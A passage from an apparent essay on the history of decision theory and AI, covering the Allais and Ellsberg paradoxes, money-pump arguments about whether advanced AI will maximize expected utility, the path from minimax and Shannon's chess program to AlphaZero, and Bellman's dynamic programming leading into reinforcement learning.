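At lunch Savage made the choices Allais expected, violating his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he changed his mind. He reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, his choice would make no difference. If one of the other eleven came up, he would be choosing between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he switched to the 11% chance of the smaller prize. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answer.

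Savage compared this to buying a car. A man about to pay $2,134.56 for a car may be tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the difference looks trifling beside the price. But when he realizes that he would not spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car, he sees that he has made a mistake.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain why one way of looking at the radio is right and the other wrong. Consistency can't decide it, because Savage could also have satisfied his theory by keeping the 10% chance of the larger prize and giving up the certain one. The same was true of his example of the five coin tosses.

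Allais instead concluded from the same choices that the axioms were wrong, because a very prudent person who understood probability could make both. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing may matter a great deal to someone who could have had a million for certain, but very little to someone who will probably get nothing anyway. Mongin argues that Allais was making a normative claim about how a rational person ought to choose, and that later economists mostly treated it as a descriptive claim about how people do choose.

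Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, attributes the disagreement to different ideas of what an axiom is. For Allais, every axiom was an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage worked with generalized characterizations. This account can be reconciled with Mongin's reading because Allais also wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality". If we can find out what is rational by watching how reasonable people choose, an observation can count against a norm.

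### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's example uses known odds. Ellsberg, who became famous ten years later for leaking the Pentagon Papers, was interested in unknown ones. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if you win:

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
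| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If such a person has a subjective probability for each color, the first preference means that P(black) is less than P(red). The second means that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) is greater than P(red). No set of probabilities fits both choices, whatever the person's utility for $100.

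Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not follow Savage's postulates in such cases and do not want to. He considered their behavior deliberate and orderly, and described it with a simple decision rule. One way to get both choices is to compare the worst cases in the table, which is minimax reasoning applied to probabilities.

A defender of Savage can reply that we have no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones. If we treat the two colors alike, black has a probability of 1/3 and the bets in each pair are equally good, so someone who pays to avoid the unknown odds seems to be wasting money. But Ellsberg denied the assumption behind this reply, that ignorance about the urn should count the same as knowing that it holds 30 black balls. The dispute mattered at RAND because analysts there had to advise on wars whose odds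 nobody knew.

### How departures became errors

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory to explain choices like Allais's, without arguing that those choices are rational. In it, people value gains and losses rather than total wealth, and they weight each outcome by a function of its probability rather than by the probability itself. The step from certainty to a 1% risk feels much larger to them than the step from an 11% chance to a 10% chance.

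Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone values 1 million at 1 and 5 million at 1.2. They give a weight of 0.19 to a 10% chance, 0.20 to an 11% chance and 0.70 to an 89% chance. The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is then worth 0.19 × 1.2 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.928, less than the certain million's value of 1. But the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.228 and the 11% chance of 1 million only 0.20, so this person makes both of Allais's choices.

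Kahneman and Tversky kept expected utility theory as the standard for rational choice. In a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, they called the consequences of these departures "normatively unacceptable" and wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them. On this view, most people would change their minds, as Savage did, if someone pointed out the conflict. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has since proposed this as a test of rationality, under which a choice is irrational for a person if they want to change it after someone explains the theory to them.

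Tversky had already tried something similar in 1974, when he and Paul Slovic gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the sure-thing principle. This was weak evidence, because the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

A larger experiment at the University of Osnabrück had much the same result. In it, 147 people chose between lotteries, knowing that one of their choices would be played for real money. At first, 87 of them satisfied the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. The experimenters then showed the violators an argument like Savage's and everyone else an argument like Allais's, and let them all choose again. This time 32 of the 60 violators satisfied the principle, but 33 of the other 87 violated it. That left 61 violators, 50 of whom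 made Allais's pair of choices, a pattern that had not stood out before the arguments.

People seem to like the sure-thing principle better in the abstract than when they make particular choices. The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people select rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the principle. Three-quarters of these people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither.

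These results can't establish what rationality requires, since a majority can be wrong about that. But Kahneman and Tversky's statement that people normally correct themselves is a claim about behavior, and it looks too strong for the sure-thing principle, where some people accept Savage's correction but many don't.

If people violate the axioms only by mistake, because of limited attention or misleading feelings about certainty, a machine without these weaknesses should obey them. Omohundro reasoned this way when he expected the economists' model of a rational agent to describe AI better than it describes people. But if Ellsberg was right, even a machine that makes no mistakes might avoid bets with unknown odds, and researchers can test whether real AI systems do. Omohundro's conclusion therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on human intuitions about which choices are mistakes.

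### Paying for what you already have

The usual argument is that an agent who breaks the axioms will lose something it values. Omohundro's circular taxi rides were a simple example. Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a series of offers that exploits someone's preferences in this way. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four axioms this way.

In one of his examples, a dean in 1955 offers you a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You prefer this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and you prefer the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the better title is worth more to you than $500. But an extra $1,000 matters more to you than the difference in title between full and assistant professor, so you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean lets you switch from full to assistant professor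 for $20. You then pay another $20 to become an associate professor, and another $20 to become a full professor again. You now have the job you started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same trades again.

You can avoid this if you know which three offers are coming. You would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave you a full professor and $60 poorer. You would rather refuse the second offer and remain an assistant professor, having paid $20 for a job you like better than the original.

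Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean first asks for $20 to leave you alone with your full professorship. If you refuse, he will offer you the associate professorship for free, and if you refuse that too, the assistant professorship, also for free. You know you would accept the last offer, so you would take the associate professorship to avoid ending up as an assistant professor. Refusing to pay now would therefore make you an associate professor, and you would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So you pay the dean to keep a job you already have, even though you know exactly what he is going to do.

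A similar pump works on Allais's choices. Suppose you have a ticket that depends on a fair coin. On heads, you get an 11% chance of 1 million. On tails, you get a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, a trader will offer you a swap for $2. On heads, you can have a 10% chance of 5 million instead, and on tails, you can have 1 million for certain.

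If you have the preferences that Allais described, you will accept the swap either way. But the two swaps together leave your overall chances before the toss unchanged, at 5% for 5 million, 50% for 1 million and 45% for nothing. You can foresee spending $2 on the same odds, so if the trader offers to go away for $1, you will pay him.

An obvious way out is to decide beforehand to refuse every offer and stick to that, in the spirit of Savage's "Look before you leap". Gustafsson replies that once the coin has landed, you prefer to swap and the plan no longer gets you anything you want, so refusing would mean acting against your own preferences. Kavka's toxin puzzle involves the same difficulty.

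The reply is quite persuasive about what is rational at that moment, but less so about machines. An engineer could build a machine that carries out its plans even after it has stopped preferring them, and it would keep its money whether or not we call it rational.

### An agent that cannot rank everything

Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of the other three axioms assume it. Completeness also caused trouble for the owner of the oil company, who was uneasy about drilling next to a burial ground.

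Suppose a preservation society offers her $1,000 to leave the site alone, and she can't rank this against drilling. If she were indifferent, cutting the payment to $900 would make her prefer drilling, but she still can't rank the two. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps in her preferences.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. He offers her drilling rights in exchange for the $1,000 agreement, then offers her a $900 agreement for the drilling rights. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose $100. But she can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has turned down. After giving up the $1,000 agreement, she can keep the drilling rights but can't take the $900 agreement.

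The rule never forces her to choose something she likes less, as long as she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. To force such a choice, the rule would have to exclude an option X because it is worse than an option A she gave up earlier, and leave her with an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, so everything still open to her would be worse than A. Since she knew what offers were coming, she would have foreseen this and kept A.

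The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that advanced AI systems could follow this rule and so have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, so such a system would not be a utility maximizer. Thornley also objected to the common practice of citing theorems to show that agents who violate the axioms lose out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Abraham Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky pointed to, is about losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

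Gustafsson, who had already considered a similar defense, gives the best reply. He thinks a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. Once the $1,000 is gone, it is a sunk cost, and since the owner doesn't prefer drilling to $900, taking the $900 is not irrational.

If he is right, a longer series of offers can exploit even a cautious owner. She starts with the $1,000 agreement, and the trader offers her one for $990 instead. If she keeps refusing, he will offer $980, then drilling rights, and finally slightly worse drilling rights. She might accept that last offer, so to be safe she would take the better rights when he offered them. At the $980 offer, she would therefore be choosing between $980 and the better rights, and might pick either. Refusing the $990 could leave her with $980 and can't lead to anything she prefers to $990, so she accepts it, although she could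 have kept $1,000 by refusing every offer.

With the rule, she can safely refuse everything, since after turning down $990 she will not take $980. The disagreement is therefore about whether earlier options may affect a later choice. Gustafsson may be right that they shouldn't matter to a rational person, but a machine could still keep a list of what it has turned down and use it to avoid losses. The argument for completeness fails as a prediction about AI unless there is some other reason to expect machines not to do this.

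### Would a machine need full protection?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the AI version of the argument. Its premises are that any agent that breaks an axiom is open to exploitation and that advanced AI will not be. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

Bales is less worried than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the exploitation argument for it succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves. One reason is that an owner who gives up $1,000 for drilling rights and then refuses $900 acts from then on as if she prefers drilling to $900. But we could not have predicted this from her earlier preferences.

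Bales thinks continuity is the clearest gap in the money-pump arguments. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay just as much to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or anything smaller. This may be unwise, but the penny buys a little safety, so the loss is not guaranteed. Gustafsson agrees that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. Bales adds that an AI built to promote well-being might have such preferences if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

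Bales also doubts that an advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Companies face strong commercial pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Z | X | Y |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company's board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Y over Z, and Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Z over X, so the board has the same circular preferences as the professor. Companies survive despite such preferences, presumably because few people can exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

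Someone running a money pump has to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants. Anyone in that position can often exploit the agent more simply, such as by lying to it. Someone who understands the stock market better can also take money from a perfectly consistent investor, so a developer might do more good by teaching an AI about finance than by removing its last inconsistencies. Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation.

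Gustafsson would say that none of this matters, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. That is a fair answer about what rationality requires. But predictions about machines do depend on what they will meet, because developers and training will mostly remove the faults that cause trouble. Bales therefore accepts a weaker claim, that AI will tend to come closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation.

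### When two outcomes count as the same

Even a machine that satisfied every axiom might be hard to predict. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences may be cyclic, or it may want a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. If we count the same fruit at different times as different outcomes, a utility function fits its behavior perfectly. With enough freedom to describe outcomes, we can find a utility function for anything an agent does, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes one.

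The same move can reconcile Allais's choices with the axioms. Suppose regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million much worse than just getting nothing. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million, 1.2 for 5 million and −2 for nothing with regret. The gamble is then worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99, so the certain million is better. In the choice between small chances, there is no certain prize to regret turning down, so the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.12 and the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.11. Both of Allais's choices now maximize expected utility, and Savage's notion of a consequence is broad enough to include the regret.

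Gustafsson limits the move by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. But the axioms don't determine which differences are worth caring about. Someone has to decide whether regret is a real harm or a mistake before using the axioms to judge Allais's choices, much as someone has to choose a small world first.

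Predictions about AI require the same thing. We can predict a good deal about a machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible, because that goal stays the same over time and another win always advances it.

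## What did chess carry from game theory into AI?

Chess has a fixed goal and was one of the first problems to which AI researchers applied game theory. They borrowed less from the theory than the shared vocabulary of games, strategies and payoffs suggests.

### From parlor games to Shannon's machine

Von Neumann proved his theorem about mixed strategies in zero-sum games in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlor Games", 1928). It was his first paper on games, and he didn't publish another for sixteen years, according to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Chess doesn't need this theorem, because the players move in turn and see the whole board, so neither has to randomize. It needs only the simpler result that, with perfect play, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

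Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's book for this result. He imagined two players with the "unlimited intellect" that game theory assumes. They would draw for colors and look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or offer a draw. Shannon also explained why the result was no practical help. A player could in principle follow every line of play to the end and work backward, but there are about 10¹²⁰ lines, and a machine that calculated one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. In 1965 Richard Bellman showed that a computer could work backward this way through endgames (Chessprogramming wiki, *Richard E. Bellman*).

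Shannon therefore needed something that the theory didn't supply, a way to judge an unfinished game. He proposed an evaluation function f(P), a formula that scores a position P from White's point of view. It first works out a total for each side:

total = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Here k, q, r, b, n and p are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns a side has, w is the number of its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and m is the number of legal moves open to it. The score f(P) is White's total minus Black's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, but also has one more doubled pawn and ten fewer legal moves. Then f(P) is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, an advantage of half a pawn for White. The values of the pieces came from the experience of chess players, and Shannon called the 0.5 and 0.1 in the formula his own rough estimates.

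### Searching the tree

The program tries its own moves and the opponent's replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and rates each move by the reply that is worst for it. Suppose White has three moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Value after Black's first reply | Value after Black's second reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 2 |
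| Third | 5 | 4 | 4 |

White picks the third move, which has the best worst case. To look further ahead, the program works back from the end of the tree, taking the smallest value on Black's turns and the largest on White's.

This is minimax, but it doesn't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Minimax needs only the order of the six values, while expected utility also depends on the distances between them. If Black chose replies by tossing a coin, the second move would be best, with an average of 5.5 against 5 for the first and 4.5 for the third. Lowering the 9 to 7.5 keeps the values in the same order but reduces the second move's average to 4.75, which makes the first move best. The minimax choice is the third move either way, so Shannon's program didn't need the lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used to measure utility.

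A method called alpha-beta pruning makes the same choice while checking fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees White at least 3, it checks Black's first reply to the second move and finds a 2. The second move therefore can't guarantee White more than 2, so the program skips the 9. It still has to check both replies to the third move. If it had started with the third move, which guarantees 4, it could have skipped both the 7 and the 9.

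The savings can be enormous in a deeper search. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁶ = 729 million positions after three moves by each side, and evaluating them all would take about twelve minutes at a microsecond each. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's formula for the fewest positions the program must evaluate if it always tries the best move first. For W moves at each turn and an even number of turns D, the formula is 2W^(D/2) − 1. Here that makes 53,999 positions, which would take about a twentieth of a second. No program can reliably identify the best move before searching, so real savings are smaller.

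Programmers, not game theorists, found this shortcut. In a passage reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, John McCarthy recalled that people play this way but that Turing and Shannon had not noticed that they do. McCarthy, Arthur Samuel, and Newell and Simon all used approximations of the method before others proved that the full version gives the same answer as minimax.

### Selecting moves or trying them all

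Shannon called programs that examine every move to a fixed depth "type A" and programs that examine only selected moves "type B". He expected type A to be slow and weak. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one of them considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Shannon seems to have favored type B mainly for its efficiency, though Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence* (2011), says the reason was that it imitated human play. Shannon denied that programmers should design the strategy "in our own image", and thought a computer should rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do.

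Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their 1958 chess program to imitate people. It worked from a list of goals, such as keeping the king safe and controlling the center. It generated moves that might serve each goal, then looked ahead to see whether they were acceptable. One of its options was to satisfice, taking the first move that was good enough. Ensmenger explains that Newell and Simon valued chess programs only as attempts to simulate human thought, and wanted them to make good moves for the right reasons.

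But a selective program can discard the best move. Shannon had warned that moves that seem to give away a piece are often very strong. A type A program considers every such move, though it may not search deeply enough to show why the move is strong. It also gets stronger as computers get faster. In the playoff for the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which had special chess hardware, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for having less chess knowledge.

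IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. Deep Blue's strength came mostly from the exhaustive search that Newell, Shaw and Simon had tried to avoid. It wasn't purely type A, though, because it searched forcing lines more deeply, as Shannon had recommended.

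### Learning to evaluate

IBM's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them still had to choose what Deep Blue's evaluation function measured. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own function based on the results of its games, but the methods he knew of seemed impractical. Hans Berliner, a chess champion who had studied under Newell and Simon, wrote in a tribute after Simon's death in 2001 (reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki) that there had been no hope of a program that played in a human style until neural networks could learn. He doubted that anyone would try to build one now that brute force had succeeded.

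In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gave each move a probability, which guided AlphaZero's search for a move. It also gave the position a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and training brought the network's values closer to the games' results and its probabilities closer to the moves that the search had favored. A better network made the search better, which produced better games to learn from.

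During a search, AlphaZero repeatedly goes down the tree, each time taking the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has continued from the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried one move 84 times and another 16 times, with averages of 0.30 and 0.20 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first scores 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/85, or about 0.37, and the second 0.20 + 0.4 × 10/17, or about 0.44. The search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because it has explored that move much less.

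In DeepMind's first match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match under better conditions, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

These results partly vindicate Newell, Shaw and Simon, since AlphaZero chose well where to look and beat a program that examined nearly a thousand times as many positions. But AlphaZero learned where to look from its own games, and programs modeled on human expertise never produced a champion, as Kun notes in discussing Recht's book.

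AlphaZero also moved away from minimax. It averages the values it finds instead of passing the worst one back up the tree, so a single misjudged position has less effect. The average still tends toward the minimax value, because the search spends most of its time on each side's best replies. The network estimates the average result of a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This makes AlphaZero closer than Deep Blue to a utility maximizer, with those numbers as its utilities.

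Learned evaluation has since become standard, though often with the older kind of search. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and later removed the handwritten evaluation function, but they kept alpha-beta pruning. The result is essentially Shannon's design with a learned f(P). In 2024 DeepMind researchers reported a network that played fast online games at grandmaster strength without searching ahead, but it had learned from evaluations of positions that Stockfish produced by searching.

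### The fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified using expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. Ensmenger extends the comparison, probably further than Kronrod intended, by noting that fruit flies suited the study of inheritance and that the geneticists who adopted them neglected embryology. Chess already had ratings, tournaments and a notation for recording games, so programmers could easily show progress by winning. Programs using minimax won, and programmers largely abandoned the alternatives. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

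Ensmenger thinks minimax came to dominate AI as a whole as well as computer chess, but his evidence is weaker for the wider field. In 1991 Marsland wrote that AI researchers still didn't readily accept that deep search could make up for a lack of knowledge, which would be odd if minimax had taken over their field. Ensmenger's view that computer chess had no "second act" is also out of date. AlphaZero used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and the Computer History Museum associates that victory with AI's turn to neural networks.

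Chess may have mattered more for what it let researchers take for granted: fixed rules, a known goal, one opponent, and nothing hidden on the board. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal were sharply defined, and he hoped work on it would lead to machines that could translate languages or make "strategic decisions in simplified military operations". But in a real war the enemy hides its forces, allies have their own aims, and people within a government may disagree about what would count as winning. Players in RAND's political game had to deal with all of these problems.

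Poker programs, unlike chess programs, must work without full information. A player who bets only with good cards reveals them by betting, so a strong program must sometimes bluff, which requires the mixed strategies that chess programs could ignore. Many poker programs find these strategies by tracking regret. In the first section's zero-sum game, suppose Row plays the first row and Column plays the second column. Row loses 1 but would have gained 1 by playing the second row, so Row adds 2 to the regret for that row. Each player keeps a running total for each move and chooses among the moves with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If both players do this for long enough, the share of rounds in which Row plays the first row approaches 3/7, the minimax solution.

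In 2015 Michael Bowling, who later worked on the reward hypothesis, and three colleagues used a version of this method to essentially solve a two-player form of poker. Pluribus (2019) beat professionals at six-player tables where, unlike in two-player poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy can lose on average. Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A program that has only played itself may predict moves that no person would make, so Cicero's designers kept its plans close to human play.

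This is a good reply to the points about hidden information and multiple players, but not to those about rules and goals. Poker and Diplomacy have fixed rules and a way to score the result, so the programs' designers did not have to decide what counted as winning.

Game theory shaped AI's methods mostly through one idea, minimax. Shannon knew von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and turned minimax into a procedure that chess programs still use. Those programs did not need mixed strategies, coalitions or utilities measured by lotteries, which take up much of the book. Mixed strategies became important in AI decades later, mainly through poker. Most of what made chess programs strong, including evaluation functions, alpha-beta pruning and self-play, came from chess players and programmers.

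## What did dynamic programming carry from RAND into AI?

In the early 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming at RAND as a method for making decisions whose results depend partly on chance, such as when to repair a machine. Like a chess program, it works backward from the end of each possible sequence of moves. Its central equation now underlies much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Unlike minimax, dynamic programming averages over possible outcomes, so it links RAND more directly to AI systems that maximize an expected value.

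### The gold mines

Bellman was a mathematician at Stanford who spent his summers at RAND. In passages from his autobiography reprinted by Dreyfus, Bellman recalls asking Ed Paxson of RAND in 1949 what the organization was interested in. Paxson suggested decisions made in several stages.

Bellman also wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the fall of 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, who turned red at the word "research". "Programming" meant planning, as in linear programming, and he thought nobody could use "dynamic" as an insult. The story can't be quite right, because Bellman used the name in the title of a 1952 paper and Wilson didn't take office until January 1953. He may have combined several memories.

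*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes an early problem about two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. A delicate machine can work in either mine. On each trip, it either survives and digs out a fixed share of the mine's remaining gold, or digs nothing and breaks beyond repair. The problem is to decide which mine it should work in first. According to *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007), the machine stood for a bomber with an atomic bomb, and the gold stood for damage to two targets. The problem came from a RAND study of repeated nuclear strikes, at a time when bombs were scarce.

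Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mine holds 100 units of gold. In Anaconda the machine survives 90% of the time and takes a fifth of the gold, so a trip yields 0.9 × 20 = 18 on average. In Bonanza it survives 60% of the time and takes half, for an average of 30. Bonanza looks better, but the order matters:

- Anaconda first, then Bonanza: 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45
- Bonanza first, then Anaconda: 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8

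Bellman's rule is to divide each mine's expected yield by the chance of losing the machine there and choose the mine with the larger result. Here the results are 180 for Anaconda and 75 for Bonanza. Each successful trip to Anaconda reduces its result by a fifth, so the machine should go there four times before its first trip to Bonanza. Two of Bellman's colleagues soon found that the rule can fail with three mines.

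Bellman was struck that a rule for acting was easier to write down than the amount of gold. He called such a rule a policy. It gives an action for every situation the decision maker might be in, so nobody has to fix the whole sequence beforehand. A problem with ten stages, two possible states and two actions has about a million policies, because there are twenty separate choices to make, but someone who works backward from the last stage needs to evaluate only 40 options.

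Others had used similar reasoning. Klein describes how Pierre Massé, an engineer in wartime France, worked out how much water to release from reservoirs each month to save coal. Massé compared the value of using water now with the expected value of keeping it. Kenneth Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak applied similar reasoning to stocks of spare parts, with money from the Office of Naval Research. Bellman contributed a general method. Von Neumann submitted Bellman's first public paper on it to the National Academy of Sciences.

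Dynamic programming requires someone to supply the probabilities and the objective. RAND spent heavily on the probabilities, and by 1950 Paxson's group had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations. For the objective, Marschak and M. R. Mickey considered counting the expected loss of lives in a 1951 RAND report on choosing weapons, but looked only at the chance of victory that a given budget could buy. Dynamic programming works equally well with either objective. Bellman later doubted that people could state their objectives precisely enough.

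### The Bellman equation

Bellman's method relies on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever you do first, your later decisions must be the best ones for the situation you are then in. When a colleague objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman agreed and added that it was not even precise.

In its modern form, the equation applies to a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Let V(s) be the most that an agent in state s can expect to earn from now on. If it takes action a, it receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). By the principle of optimality, everything after that is worth V(s′). So

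V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × [the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

As in Hibbard's equations, the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. It also keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Bellman (1957) wrote *A Markovian Decision Process* with factory machines in mind. A manager must decide whether to keep producing, inspect the machine for hidden faults or replace parts. The state is the number of items the machine has made since someone last checked each possible source of trouble. Bellman minimized the average cost per item over a long run and did not discount future costs.

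A smaller example shows how the equation works. A good machine earns 10 per period and has a 50% chance of wearing out by the next. When the machine is worn, the owner can either run it, earning 4 and leaving it worn, or spend the period repairing it, paying 3 and earning nothing, so that it is good again by the next period. The discount factor is 0.9 per period.

If the owner never repairs, a worn machine is worth V(worn) = 4 + 0.9 × V(worn), which gives 40. A good one is worth

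V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(good) + 0.5 × 40]

which gives about 50.9. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, then V(worn) = −3 + 0.9 × V(good), and solving the two equations together gives about 59.7 for a good machine and 50.7 for a worn one. Repairing is clearly better, although it costs 7 in the first period compared with running the worn machine. An owner with a discount below about 0.74 should not repair, so the discount is part of the goal and can change what the agent does.

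The equation uses expected values, but Bellman did not derive them from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He wrote in his 1954 paper that once chance is involved, it no longer makes sense to speak simply of maximizing the return, and "we must agree" to judge a policy by some average. This average is a convention, and using it isn't always the same as maximizing expected utility, as the small oil company's refusal to drill showed. Klein reports that Bellman also tried a nonlinear utility function in the gold problem, so he knew of this difference.

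### From known odds to learning

Ronald Howard, who later named decision analysis, found a faster way to solve such problems, called policy iteration. It starts with any policy, works out what each state is worth under it, and then looks for a better action in each state. Bellman (1953) had suggested a similar approach in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Howard (1960) presented his method in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, a book based on his MIT doctoral thesis. One of its examples is a taxi driver in three towns who can cruise for passengers, wait at a cab stand or, in two of the towns, wait for a radio call.

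For the machine, we can start with a policy of never repairing. A good machine is then worth 50.9 and a worn one 40. Repairing the worn machine once would be worth −3 + 0.9 × 50.9 = 42.8, which is more than 40, so the owner switches to repairing it whenever it is worn. The values rise to 59.7 and 50.7. Running the worn machine for one more period would now be worth 4 + 0.9 × 50.7 = 49.6, which is less than 50.7, so the policy can't be improved. Howard's method removed the need to carry values backward through a long series of stages, but it still required all the probabilities and rewards.

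RAND's mathematicians also worked on problems in which the decision maker doesn't know these things. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba considered cases ranging from complete knowledge of the underlying process to total ignorance, with more information arriving as the process continues.

Arthur Samuel of IBM seems to have started from Shannon's paper on chess, not from Bellman's work. His checkers program, which he described in 1959, scored positions with a weighted sum of features, much as Shannon had proposed. When a search several moves ahead gave a position a different score from the one the formula gave it directly, the program learned by adjusting the weights to bring the two scores closer. Checkers has far too many positions to store a separate value for each, so Samuel's program used the formula instead, which meant giving up any guarantee of finding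 the best policy.

Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning, which he set out in a 1988 paper, uses the same idea without needing a search or a model of the environment. After each step, the program compares its estimate for the old state with the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the new state. It then moves the old estimate a little toward the new total:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

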